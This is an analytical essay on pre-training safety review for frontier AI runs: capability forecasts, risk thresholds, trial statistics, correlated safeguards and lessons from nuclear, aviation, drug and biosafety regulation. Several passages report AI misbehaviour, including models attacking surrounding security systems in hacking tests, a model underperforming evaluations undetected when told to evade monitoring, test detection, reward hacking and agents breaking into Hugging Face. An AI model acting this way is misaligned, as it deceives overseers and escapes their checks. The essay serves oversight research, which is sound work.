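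Both methods need a trained model, so they can't be used before pretraining. An examiner could use them on the starting checkpoint of an RL run. If the plan calls for a million attempts at tasks, the examiner could test a few thousand to estimate how often that checkpoint would misbehave over the full million. The test couldn't be used to predict how that rate would change as the model learned.

### Dispositions, and abilities without a test

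A few studies try to forecast how training will change a model's behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, describes a method that uses measurements taken during training to predict later reward hacking. Given one run that will end in reward hacking and one that won't, the method assigns the first a higher risk 82 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The survey also cites work that used signals available before fine-tuning to predict how well aligned the resulting model would be. This is closer to what an examiner needs because the prediction is made before training, but fine-tuning usually changes a model much less than a frontier RL run does.

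These forecasts are possible because researchers already know how to recognise reward hacking and can compare their predictions with the results. If nobody has thought of an ability, researchers have no earlier scores to extrapolate from and no results to check a forecast against. The same applies to a disposition that people suspect but can't measure, such as a willingness to deceive only when the model is sure nobody can find out.

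*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes estimating how much a new model would help someone cause harm from its scores on public benchmarks, using past experiments with people to link the two. The proposal is for minor updates to existing models, and human trials would still serve as spot checks. Before training, the benchmark scores would also have to be forecast, which would add error to the estimate.

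Lourie, Cho and colleagues cite evidence that models with the same loss have the same abilities if they were pretrained on the same data, even when nobody could have named those abilities beforehand. A forecast loss well below that of every earlier model therefore suggests that the new model will have new abilities, but not what they will be.

The table compares how far ahead researchers have forecast each target.

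| Target | How far ahead | Reported error | Available before the run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss (GPT-4) | At least 10,000 times the compute | "High accuracy", without a figure | Yes |
| Selected coding problems (GPT-4) | At least 1,000 times the compute | Very accurate for one group, worse for the easiest | Yes |
| Accuracy on 66 known tests | Later in training | About 2 percentage points on average | No |
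| Success on familiar RL problems | 2 to 3 times the compute | Close match; ceiling varies by about 0.02 between runs | No |
| Worst answer from an existing model | 100 times as many requests | Within a factor of ten in 86% of misuse forecasts | For the starting checkpoint only |
| Later reward hacking | During training | Ranks 82% of pairs correctly | No |
| Abilities and dispositions without a test | No forecast that anyone could score | Unknown | No |

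Forecasts extend furthest for the loss of a base model, which has no tools and has not yet learned to pursue tasks. For reinforcement learning, where a model learns to act, the best published forecasts are made only after the run has started and extend to two or three times the compute already used.

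## How to set a pass mark for a capability nobody has seen

Even with a good forecast, an examiner needs a pass mark to decide whether a run may start. If a developer expects its next model to score 40 on a test of hacking skill, someone still has to decide what score would be too high and what chance of reaching it is acceptable.

Hacking is the easy case, because people can measure the ability and only the new model's level is unknown. They have no valid test for whether a model is willing to deceive only when nobody can find out. They wouldn't even know to test for an ability that nobody has thought of.

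A fixed pass mark works only for a measurable ability. An examiner can enforce a limit of 60 on a hacking test, but a committee that set the same limit for the suspected deception would have no scale to apply it to. Lowering the hacking limit to 50 wouldn't help unless deception happened to increase with hacking skill.

Some hazards have no name only because nobody has looked for them. Most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve company policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and most companies scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks. A standard could require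 companies to search for unknown hazards before training. The search would probably find some that people could then learn to test for, but it could never show that it had found them all.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

Setting a limit on the harm itself would avoid the need to pick an ability. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines a risk threshold as a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that people will accept. For example, the limit might be that the chance of criminals using a model to cause a given amount of damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. A capability threshold instead specifies an ability, such as finding and exploiting software flaws without help, that serves as a sign of that risk.

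Capability is an imperfect sign of risk, since risk also depends on who can use the model, how many people want to do harm, how skilled they are, and how well their targets have prepared. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) also states that capabilities alone give an incomplete picture.

Developers still prefer capability thresholds because they can test a model's capabilities but can only estimate its risk. Koessler and colleagues explain that these estimates are poor because there have been few incidents to learn from and nobody understands well why AI systems fail. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know their models, and governments, which know more about attackers and vulnerable targets. A company that wants to proceed could use this uncertainty to justify a low estimate.

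A company that chooses capability thresholds without thinking about risk may tolerate far more expected harm in biology than in cybersecurity without noticing. It may also decide, once the results are in, that the risk was acceptable all along. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds. The developer or regulator first states the tolerable risk, then models how a capability could lead to harm, and finally estimates the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the limit without further safeguards. After that, the developer only has to test for the capability. Because the risk estimates are so unreliable, Koessler and colleagues would use the derived level alongside expert judgement when setting the threshold.

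Few companies have taken even the first step of defining a tolerable risk. Stelling and colleagues found that all twelve policies scored below 25 per cent on this. Laws in California and New York define a severity but not a probability. They describe catastrophic risk as a contribution to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, according to Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. Other industries offer no obvious probability to copy, since the yearly chances they accept of an accident that kills 1,000 people range from one in a million to one in 100 billion.

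The parties would also have to agree on a baseline. If every company compares its new model with the models its competitors already sell, each release may add little risk while the total keeps growing. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies might then behave recklessly, partly because they expect their competitors to.

### From a tolerable harm to a test score

Anterola and colleagues try to carry out the derivation for cyberattacks. For each type of attack, they calculate

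expected yearly harm = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts per year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm from each success. They subtract the harm expected without AI and add up the differences across all types of attack. They then adjust the total for how widely the developer makes the model available.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals attempt one type of attack 2,000 times a year, that 1 per cent of attempts succeed, and that each success costs the victim $5 million. The expected harm is $100 million a year. A regulator decides to tolerate another $100 million a year. If the model affects only the success rate, the regulator can allow that rate to rise to 2 per cent.

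An attack usually has several stages, and all of them must succeed. If there are four equally difficult stages, an overall success rate of 1 per cent requires about 32 per cent at each stage, and 2 per cent requires about 38 per cent. A modest improvement at each stage is therefore enough to reach the 2 per cent limit. If cheap AI help also leads criminals to make 3,000 attempts instead of 2,000, the permitted overall rate falls to 1.3 per cent, or about 34 per cent at each stage.

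The examiner's next step, and the weakest, is to find the test score at which a model would raise criminals' success rate from 32 per cent per stage to 34 or 38 per cent. Anterola and colleagues use results from a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which they consider the best public evidence, though it does not directly measure success against real companies. They chose many of their other values themselves for illustration. Even the starting point is uncertain. They use an estimate of about $500 billion a year for worldwide damage from cybercrime, with a plausible range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. In biology, they found the evidence too thin to support any number.

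The exercise is still useful because it shows why two companies disagree. They may expect different numbers of attackers, or they may agree on the facts but accept different amounts of harm. It also shows when similar-looking thresholds measure different things. OpenAI's "High" level in cybersecurity depends on what the model can do, while Google DeepMind's level depends on how much additional harm people expect from it, so the same model could reach one and not the other. None of this requires the new model, so a committee could finish it before the training run begins.

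### A limit of 60 and a forecast of 40

Suppose the derivation has produced a limit of 60 on the hacking test, and the developer forecasts a score of 40. Whether the 20-point gap is enough depends on how wrong such forecasts tend to be. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of σ, the chance of exceeding the limit is

1 − Φ((60 − 40)/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a σ of 10, the limit is two standard deviations away and the chance of exceeding it is about 2 per cent. With a σ of 20, the chance is about 16 per cent. The developer has submitted the same forecast in both cases, so a pass mark has to specify a tolerated chance as well as a score.

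The table shows the highest forecast that an examiner could approve.

| Tolerated chance of exceeding 60 | Typical error of 10 | Typical error of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 50 | 40 |
| 2% | 40 | 20 |
| 0.1% | 29 | None |
| One in a million | 12 | None |

"None" means that even a forecast of zero would leave too large a chance. A developer that forecasts badly can't pass a strict standard, no matter how weak its planned model is, so it has a reason to forecast better.

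The typical size of the forecast error is also an estimate. If a developer has made ten comparable forecasts and their errors had a standard deviation of 10, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 18. If it is 18, the chance of exceeding the limit is about 13 per cent instead of 2.

The last row of the table is even less reliable, because it depends on the shape of the distribution far from the centre. Statisticians often use Student's t distribution when large errors are more common than the normal curve implies. With three degrees of freedom, which makes large errors more common, and the same standard deviation, it gives about the same 2 per cent chance as the normal curve of being off by 20 points or more in the dangerous direction. But for an error to which the normal curve assigns a one-in-a-million chance, the t distribution gives about one in 500. Ten past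 forecasts are too few to tell the two curves apart, so a claim of one in a million would depend almost entirely on which curve was chosen.

Someone also has to choose the tolerated chance of harm, for example by comparing the costs of the two possible mistakes. If F is the cost of stopping a harmless run and M is the cost of allowing a harmful one, stopping is cheaper on average when the chance of harm exceeds F/(F + M). With an F of $200 million and an M of $20 billion, the limit is about 1 per cent, so even the forecast with an error of 10 would fail. If M were $5 billion, the limit would be about 4 per cent and the run could start.

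### What 300 clean trials can establish

When a run starts from an existing checkpoint, the examiner can count the checkpoint's failures as well as rely on forecasts. As with the stop drills, about 300 trials without a failure rule out a failure rate of 1 per cent or more with 95 per cent confidence. In general, n trials without a failure put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/n, so showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million such trials.

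At $3,000 per attempt on the British institute's simulated network, 300 trials would cost $900,000 and three million would cost $9 billion. Even a failure rate of one in a million may be too high, because a model that makes a million attempts at tasks during an RL run would then have a 63 per cent chance of failing at least once.

*OpenAI's Path to Astra* (2026) reports a clean result that is easy to overrate. OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking tasks and checked whether they tried to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. The older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried in 56 per cent of tests, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but the post doesn't give the number of tests, so readers can't calculate an upper limit on Astra's true rate. If there were 100 tests, that rate could still be 3 per cent.

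Engineers faced the same problem with aircraft software. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Testers running one copy would wait more than a million years on average to see it fail. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait an average of 114 years.

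Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, ask what someone with no prior knowledge should conclude after a program has run for t₀ hours without failing. Under their assumptions, the probability that it will run for another t hours is

t₀/(t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is 50 per cent, and the chance of another million is 0.1 per cent. Anyone more confident must have other evidence, such as the developer's record with similar products. Littlewood and Strigini show that such a record adds less than people expect. If a method has succeeded on all n previous occasions and nothing else is known, the probability that it will succeed next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). A developer whose safeguards have held for five models could claim a 6/7 probability that they will hold for the next, which leaves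 a 14 per cent chance of failure.

Developers normally respond to a failed test by changing the model. The change may introduce a new fault, so they can't simply add the trials passed before it to those passed afterward. Reliability also improves more slowly as testing continues, because testers find the most frequent faults first. In one project that Littlewood and Strigini analyse, total testing time grew almost twelvefold while the average time between failures grew less than fourfold.

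Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, write that fast computers now allow very extensive simulated testing, but that this leaves doubt about whether the test environment and the judgement of each result can be trusted. This doubt applies to language models, whose results are often judged by another model. If the judge misses half of the failures, three million trials with no detected failure support only the weaker claim that the model fails less than once in 500,000 trials. Littlewood and Strigini also object to being credited with a fixed numerical limit on such claims. How strong a claim is feasible depends on the system and on how much evidence its developer can gather.

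### When trials are not independent

All of these calculations assume that the trials are independent. Suppose an examiner writes ten scenarios and rewords each 30 times to get 300 trials. If the wording never affects the result, there are effectively only ten trials, and a series with no failures rules out only failure rates above 26 per cent. If results within a scenario are weakly correlated, at 0.1, the 300 trials are equivalent to about 77 independent ones, and the upper limit is about 4 per cent. A standard should therefore set a minimum number of distinct scenarios, since a developer can produce reworded copies with almost no effort.

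Running more trials doesn't help if they all share a flaw. For example, if a model can detect tests, three million clean results may show only how it behaves when it detects a test.

Independence matters just as much when a developer combines safeguards. Butler and Finelli imagine a system controlled by the majority vote of three separately written programs, each of which fails once in a million executions. If the programs fail independently, at least two fail in about three of every trillion executions. At one execution per second, the system has about a one-in-100-million chance of failing in an hour. Without the assumption of independence, the chance could be anything from zero to about 1 per cent.

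In the 1980s, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written versions of the same program fail independently. They ran 27 versions on a million inputs and found many more simultaneous failures than independence would predict. Separate teams sometimes make similar mistakes, and, as Littlewood and Strigini explain, some inputs are harder than others for everybody. The same probably applies to AI monitors, even if they are built from different models.

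Ordinary testing may not reveal that failures are correlated. In another example from Butler and Finelli, each program fails about once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in ten million hours. A 100-year test would probably show no joint failures, so the testers might conclude that the programs were independent and overstate the system's reliability by a factor of about 300. An examiner should therefore attack all the layers of a cluster at once and give credit only for the joint failure rate that those tests support.

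### Decisions made in doubt

Developers can't wait for three million trials, so they have sometimes applied stricter safeguards without showing that a model needed them. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could use a computer, as High in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. In February 2026 it did the same in cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Briefly's *Future OpenAI models likely to pose "high" cybersecurity risk, it says* quotes the company as "planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach" that level.

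OpenAI could decide all of this before training. If it assumes the next model will reach at least High capability, it doesn't need to know what the model can do, and an examiner only has to confirm that the corresponding safeguards are in place.

With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI waited for test results. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, reports that evaluations over the previous few days had led the company to conclude that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level. On 1 September, the company concluded that Astra had reached that level.

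By then the evidence was much stronger. Astra had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had known about. In a separate expert-led assessment, it put together an attack that took control of a computer when a well-protected browser opened a file.

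OpenAI couldn't have reached either finding before training, since both depended on tests of Astra itself. A pass mark on ExploitBench wouldn't have helped much either, because a perfect score shows only that the test has become too easy. The definition of Critical is also vague. It requires working attacks on "many" hardened critical systems, and two examiners could disagree about whether the reported attacks on a browser and an operating system count as many.

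But OpenAI could have adopted the precaution earlier. Sol was already High, and the company was building its successor to be more capable. A rule that every new model must train under safeguards one level above its predecessor's would have covered Astra from the start. Such a rule would sometimes require expensive safeguards for a model that didn't need them. In this case, though, OpenAI would not have had to stop work in August that was already under way with weaker protection.

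Anthropic took a similar precaution in May 2025, when it introduced stricter protections for Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model gave significant help with chemical or biological weapons, but it could no longer rule this out. In November 2026, Anthropic did not take the same precaution with Mythos 5.2 at the higher CB-2 threshold, which covers novel weapons, although the test results were mixed.

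Nobody could have made the judgement about Mythos 5.2 before training, because it depended on what people achieved with the finished model. But Anthropic could have written the rule for interpreting the results in advance. For instance, the rule could have said that any report scoring above 5 out of 10 for feasibility, or an estimated saving of more than 30 working days, would count as crossing CB-2. (Both numbers are invented.) An examiner could then have checked the decision against the rule.

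"Cannot rule out" decisions may become more common as models get better at hiding what they can do. *OpenAI's Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately do badly in an evaluation without being detected when it was told to evade monitoring. The company stresses that this happened mainly under instruction and that Astra breaks security restrictions less often than Sol. If low scores can never rule out the highest level, every new model will need the strictest safeguards, and the levels will no longer distinguish between models.

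### Rules for a hazard nobody has named

These precautions all addressed hazards that people had already identified. A standard can only indirectly reduce the risk from a hazard nobody has thought of. The table compares five ways to do this.

| Rule | What can be fixed before training | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a margin below the limit | The size of the margin | The developer trains a weaker model than it safely could | The hazard doesn't grow with the measured score, so the margin offers no protection |
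| Take small steps between models | The largest permitted increase in compute or predicted ability | Extra runs and waiting time with nothing to show for them | The hazard appears within one step, or nobody notices it before the next |
| Test every checkpoint | The schedule, the tests and who explores the model | The cluster stands idle while staff investigate | Harm occurs between tests, or nobody looks for the right behaviour |
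| Set safeguards by general ability | The level and the safeguards it requires | A harmless model trains under expensive restrictions | A narrow but dangerous model stays below the level |
| Treat an inconclusive test as a failure | What counts as inconclusive | A harmless run doesn't start | A flawed test gives a clear but wrong pass |

Margins work well for bridges because engineers know what loads to expect and can build for twice as much. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software usually has no such measure of stress and tends to fail because of specific, unobvious combinations of events. The same problem applies to a hazard nobody has identified. Stelling and colleagues recommend margins because dangerous capabilities may appear unexpectedly. That is a good reason for a margin in hacking or biology, but a 20-point margin on a hacking test doesn't protect anyone from a hazard unrelated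 to hacking.

Developing models in small steps can limit how much more dangerous each one is than the last, even if nobody knows what the hazard is, but it doesn't prevent surprises. In ordinary engineering, designers change one part at a time and leave each version in use long enough to collect a convincing record, whereas AI developers change many things at once and move on within months. If developers increased compute tenfold in ten steps of about 26 per cent and observed the model for six weeks after each step, the waiting alone would take more than a year. Even then, a small increase in compute can bring a large change in behaviour, as the sudden jumps in some abilities suggest.

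At checkpoints, the examiner has to include some open-ended exploration, in which people and other models look through the model's work for anything strange, so that they can identify hazards nobody has named yet. But frequent testing produces false alarms. If each of 20 tests has a 5 per cent chance of raising one, independently of the others, a harmless run has a 64 per cent chance of being stopped at least once. Reducing that chance to 5 per cent would require each test to raise a false alarm only about once in 390 times. Staff would then have to ignore weaker signs, some of which would point to real hazards.

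Safeguards set by general ability apply even if nobody has listed the right hazard. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses general ability to decide whom to audit, covering any system no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of general tests. A limit on perplexity works similarly. *Frontier AI Auditing* also warns that some systems, such as those trained on particular kinds of data, may be dangerous in one area despite poor general scores. A small model trained on genetic sequences would be an obvious candidate, so a standard would need a separate rule for specialised models.

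Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that Astra's safeguards may slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. OpenAI accepted this for a model with a confirmed capability. A rule based on general ability would raise false alarms, imposing similar restrictions on models that turned out not to need them.

The rule for inconclusive tests also affects how much a developer tests. If only a clear failure can stop a run, a developer improves its chances by testing less, because a model that misbehaves in 5 per cent of trials has a 60 per cent chance of getting through ten trials without misbehaving. If the run may start only after a clear pass, the developer has to test more. For this to work, the examiner needs to define "clear", for example by requiring the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval for the misbehaviour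 rate to lie below the limit.

If the rule that a run fails without a clear pass were applied literally to unnamed hazards, it would stop every run, because no test can give a clear pass for something nobody has thought of. A workable version would apply only above a stated level of general ability. It would require a clear pass on protections that an examiner can test whatever the hazard turns out to be, such as whether the cluster can confine the starting checkpoint, whether the monitors catch planted misbehaviour, and whether staff can stop the run. It would not cover hazards that arise only after release or that defeat all three protections at once.

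A developer shouldn't choose the default alone. When a false alarm stops a run, the developer and the customers waiting for the model are harmed at once and know exactly what they have lost. But most of the harm from a miss may fall on people who had no part in the decision, as it did when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

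## What other industries approve before a thing is built or run

In nuclear power, aviation and medicine, a public regulator sets the default, rather than the company alone, often before the hazard exists. A reactor has no fuel when its builder applies for a licence, and nobody knows how a new drug affects people until someone takes it.

Regulators can make a decision before a thing is built or run because they have other evidence to examine, such as a steel vessel or a study in rats. How much AI standards can borrow from them depends on whether evidence of similar quality is available before a training run.

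### A reactor approved before construction

A company that wants to run a power reactor in the United States can first get a construction permit, based on a preliminary design, and later apply for an operating licence. The first reactor at the Vogtle plant in Georgia got its construction permit in 1974 and its full-power licence in 1987. For those 13 years, the owners were paying for a plant that the regulator might never let them run. By the end, the regulator was judging a nearly finished plant, and any change would have been very expensive. A reviewer who first sees an AI model shortly before release is in a similar position.

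The owners of Vogtle's third reactor chose a combined licence, which covers both building and running a reactor. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued it in February 2012, together with a list of inspections, tests, analyses and acceptance criteria. The owners could not load fuel until the NRC had found that the plant met every criterion.

Each entry on the list consists of a design commitment, a way to check it, and a result that counts as a pass. For example, the containment, a steel vessel around the reactor, has to hold radioactive material in after an accident. To check this, engineers pump air into the vessel until it reaches the pressure expected in an accident, then measure how much leaks out. The limit is 0.1 per cent of the air per day, and the owners knew this before anyone welded the vessel.

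The final list for Vogtle's third reactor had 398 entries. The owners reported each one as they completed it, and NRC inspectors checked a sample. In 2021 the inspectors found that workers had not kept some safety-related cables properly separate from others, and the owners had to correct this. On 3 August 2022 the NRC confirmed that the plant met all the criteria. The operators loaded fuel that October and started the first chain reaction in March 2023.

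This works because engineers can calculate the load on the vessel. They use the mass, pressure and temperature of the water in the reactor to work out how much steam a broken pipe would release, and so how strong the vessel has to be. This design must withstand about four atmospheres above normal pressure. A cluster needs a similar rating for the level of model ability its safeguards can handle, but no one can calculate the cleverest attack that a half-trained model could mount.

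Fuel loading also gives the regulator a clear point at which to refuse permission. Before the fuel is loaded, engineers can heat the water, run the pumps and open the valves without any nuclear hazard. The start of a reinforcement learning run is a comparable point, since the developer can test the off switch and the monitors beforehand. But some properties of a reactor can be observed only while it is running. Vogtle's operators therefore raised the power in steps after March, with tests at each level, and the reactor did not enter commercial service until the end of July.

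The NRC found computers harder to approve in advance than steel components, because control electronics change so quickly that a design approved years before construction would be out of date by the time the builder ordered the parts. It therefore let reactor designers submit the process they would use to design the control system, along with criteria for judging the result, and supply the details later. It allowed this only in a few technical areas, and the rest of the design had to be largely complete.

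### Safety levels for machines and their software

Factories, railways and chemical plants face the same difficulty with computers, and many of them rely on IEC 61508, an international standard first published in the late 1990s. It covers functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a system responding correctly, for instance by closing a valve when the pressure rises.

Engineers start with a hazard analysis. For illustration, suppose that high pressure would burst a tank once every ten years if nothing stopped it, and the owner decides to tolerate one burst in 50,000 years. The automatic shut-off may then fail at most once in every 5,000 times it is needed. The standard sorts such targets into four safety integrity levels.

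| Safety integrity level | Chance of dangerous failure each time a rarely needed system must act | Dangerous failures per hour for a system in constant use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ |

The shut-off in the example needs level 3. For the hardware, an engineer can work out in advance whether it will get there. If a valve develops hidden faults at a rate of λ per hour and someone tests it every T hours, the chance that it is broken when needed is roughly

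λT/2

With one test a year, a chance of 1 in 5,000 requires a λ of about 4.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, or one dangerous fault in 2,500 years of service. A manufacturer can measure a rate that low by pooling data from many valves, since 10,000 valves in use accumulate 10,000 years of service every year.

Software doesn't wear out, so any mistake in it was there from the start, and every copy will fail on the same input. An engineer therefore has no failure rate to look up, and testing can't establish the low rates that the upper levels require. IEC 61508 instead grades how people develop the software, and it recommends more rigorous methods at higher levels. At level 4 these include formal (mathematical) methods, and an independent organisation normally assesses the work.

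This means approving a process instead of a product, as a check before training would have to do. But nobody can confirm that the methods for level 4 produce software that fails less than once in 100 million hours. Engineers trust the methods because they have used them for decades on programs that people wrote line by line and can read, but nobody can read a neural network's weights that way. The 2010 edition of the standard marks software's use of artificial intelligence to correct its own faults as "not recommended" at every level above the first.

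ISO and IEC have since tried to close the gap with a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI, ISO/IEC TR 5469. It covers AI inside a safety function, ordinary safety functions that guard equipment run by AI, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. It also sorts AI technologies by whether engineers can apply the existing standards, can apply them with extra methods, or know of no adequate methods. Frontier models would presumably belong in the last group.

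The report offers guidance but contains no requirements, and ISO and IEC have been drafting a Technical Specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to supply some. This work concerns equipment with a defined job, such as a robot arm that must stop when a person comes near. It doesn't cover general-purpose models whose hazards nobody has fully listed, and it doesn't treat training as the dangerous activity. Functional safety also offers little protection against deliberate misuse.

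One part fits a training cluster quite well, because the off switch can be an ordinary safety function guarding an AI. The 59 clean stop drills in the earlier example would show a failure rate below 5 per cent, which is enough for the numerical part of level 1. Level 2 would take 299 clean drills and level 3 about 3,000. A committee could choose the level based on the harm it expects if the switch fails, as a chemical engineer would.

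### Aircraft with features the rules did not foresee

When the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) finds that an aircraft has a novel feature that its existing rules don't adequately cover, it writes special conditions for that aircraft. The manufacturer has to meet them before the FAA certifies the design.

Boeing planned to use large lithium-ion batteries in the 787, but the existing rules were written when aircraft used other types of battery. The FAA published special conditions in 2007, two years before the first flight. Among other things, they required a battery design that prevented uncontrolled increases in temperature or pressure. Boeing tested the batteries and calculated that one would emit smoke less than once in ten million flight hours.

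In January 2013 a battery caught fire in a 787 parked in Boston. Nine days later another overheated during a flight in Japan, and the crew made an emergency landing. All 787s together had flown fewer than 100,000 hours. If Boeing's figure had been right, the chance of two or more such events in 100,000 hours would have been about 1 in 20,000.

The FAA had identified the right hazard and set a sensible requirement years ahead, but the evidence that the battery met it was wrong. American accident investigators found that Boeing had assumed a short circuit inside one cell would not spread to its neighbours, and that the FAA had not caught this. Boeing changed the battery and put it in a steel box that vented outside the aircraft, so that a fire would do little harm even if the new calculations were also wrong.

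A standards body for AI could write special conditions for a novel training method in the same way. But special conditions are criteria set in advance for a product that the regulator still has to inspect. Before the FAA certified the 787, it could examine a real aircraft, and test pilots had flown the 787 for more than a year and a half.

### The first human dose

A first drug trial in people is closer to a training run, because it tests what the drug does in a human body, which nobody has seen yet. In the United States, the company sends the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its animal studies, details of how it makes the drug, and a plan for the trial. If the FDA does not object within 30 days, the trial may begin once an ethics board has approved it. Vogtle's owners, by contrast, had to wait for a positive finding.

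FDA guidance from 2005 describes how to turn the animal results into a starting dose. The company finds the highest dose that causes no harm in each species, converts it to a human equivalent, and normally divides the lowest result by at least ten. Suppose the highest harmless dose is 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight in rats and 10 in dogs. Under the guidance, the company divides the rat dose by 6.2 and the dog dose by 1.8, which gives human equivalents of 8.1 and 5.6. The first volunteer would get no more than a tenth of the lower figure, or 0.56 milligrams per kilogram.

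In 2006, six healthy men in London took an antibody called TGN1412 at a dose 500 times smaller than monkeys had tolerated. All six became critically ill within hours, but survived. Researchers later found that certain immune cells carry the drug's target in people but not in those monkeys. The safety factor of 500 didn't help because it was meant to cover people being more sensitive than monkeys to the same effect, and the monkeys had not shown this effect at all.

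A wide margin on an old model's scores would fail in the same way if the new model had an ability that the old one lacked entirely.

The London staff had also dosed the men only minutes apart, so the last man received the drug before the first fell ill. European regulators later advised companies to start with the lowest dose expected to have any effect in people, and to treat one volunteer and wait before treating the others. Testing each checkpoint before training continues follows the same reasoning. Doctors have an easier task, though, because the drug stays the same from one volunteer to the next, while a model changes between tests.

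### Laboratories rated by what they handle

American biosafety guidelines match laboratory precautions to the microbe. Work with a harmless strain of *E. coli* needs level 1, tuberculosis bacteria generally need level 3, and Ebola virus needs level 4, where staff wear sealed suits or work through gloves in closed cabinets. Because the level depends largely on which microbe the lab will handle, an inspector can check the airlocks and filters before any sample arrives.

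The guidelines also place a poorly known microbe in level 4 if it is closely related to a level 4 agent, until there is enough evidence to move it. A developer would follow the same rule by assuming the next model is at least as dangerous as the last.

Advance approval works less well when researchers make something new. Australian scientists reported in 2001 that they had added a single gene to the mousepox virus, hoping to make mice infertile. The altered virus killed mice with natural resistance and many that had been vaccinated. The precautions for the experiment were based on the virus the scientists started with. In 2017 the US government began requiring a special review before it funded work reasonably expected to create a more dangerous pandemic pathogen. Reviewers have to forecast what an experiment will produce, and nobody would have sent them the mousepox study, because its result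 was a surprise.

In November an unsigned American policy document, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), proposed hazard levels for AI based on biosafety levels and the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear facilities. Federal standards, defence, intelligence and health agencies would work with the national laboratories to define the levels and would set safeguards for each. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test them against real incidents and publish them within six months.

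Six months seems optimistic, given the information available to the two existing systems on which the scheme is modeled. The Department of Energy sorts many facilities by the amount of radioactive material inside. Under its 1992 standard, 8.4 grams of plutonium-239 put a building in the lowest nuclear category and 900 grams put it in the next. Staff can weigh plutonium before they bring it in, but the corresponding quantity for AI would be a model's dangerous ability, which nobody can measure before training.

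Under the document's proposal, government examiners would review safeguards "as models are built", so it does call for oversight before release. But it doesn't explain how an examiner would assign a level to a model that doesn't exist yet. The obvious choices are to use the predecessor's level, as with a relative of Ebola, or the planned computing power, which is at least similar to a weight.

### The collider and the flawed argument

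Physicists have had to show in advance that an experiment would not cause a catastrophe. Before CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, started its Large Hadron Collider in 2008, some people feared that its collisions would create a black hole or another object that could destroy the Earth. Five physicists, most of them on CERN's staff, reviewed these risks and found no reason for concern.

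Their main argument relied on collisions that already happen in nature, not on predicting what the collider's would produce. Particles from space strike the Earth all the time, some with far more energy than the machine could supply. The physicists calculated that the Earth had already survived the equivalent of about 100,000 of the collider's full research programmes.

Critics pointed out that anything a cosmic ray creates would keep moving at enormous speed and might pass straight through the planet, while a slow black hole from the collider might stay and grow. Two physicists, one of them among the five reviewers, therefore studied dead stars dense enough to stop even the fast objects. Such stars have survived for a very long time, so either the black holes don't form or they do no harm within any period that matters.

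One of the reviewers, Michelangelo Mangano, later spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a meeting in Oxford, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why nobody should take a number like that at face value. An expert's calculation gives the probability of disaster if the argument behind it is sound. Writing D for the disaster, S for a sound argument and F for a flawed one, the probability that matters is

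P(D) = P(S) × P(D | S) + P(F) × P(D | F)

The last term is the chance that the argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if it is. In their example a report puts the risk at one in a billion. The argument looks very solid, so they allow one chance in 1,000 that it is flawed and, if it is, one chance in 1,000 of catastrophe:

P(D) = 0.999 × 10⁻⁹ + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

The risk is just over one in a million, about 1,000 times the reported figure of one in a billion. Lowering the reported figure to 10⁻⁴⁰ barely changes the total, because nearly all of the risk comes from the possible flaw.

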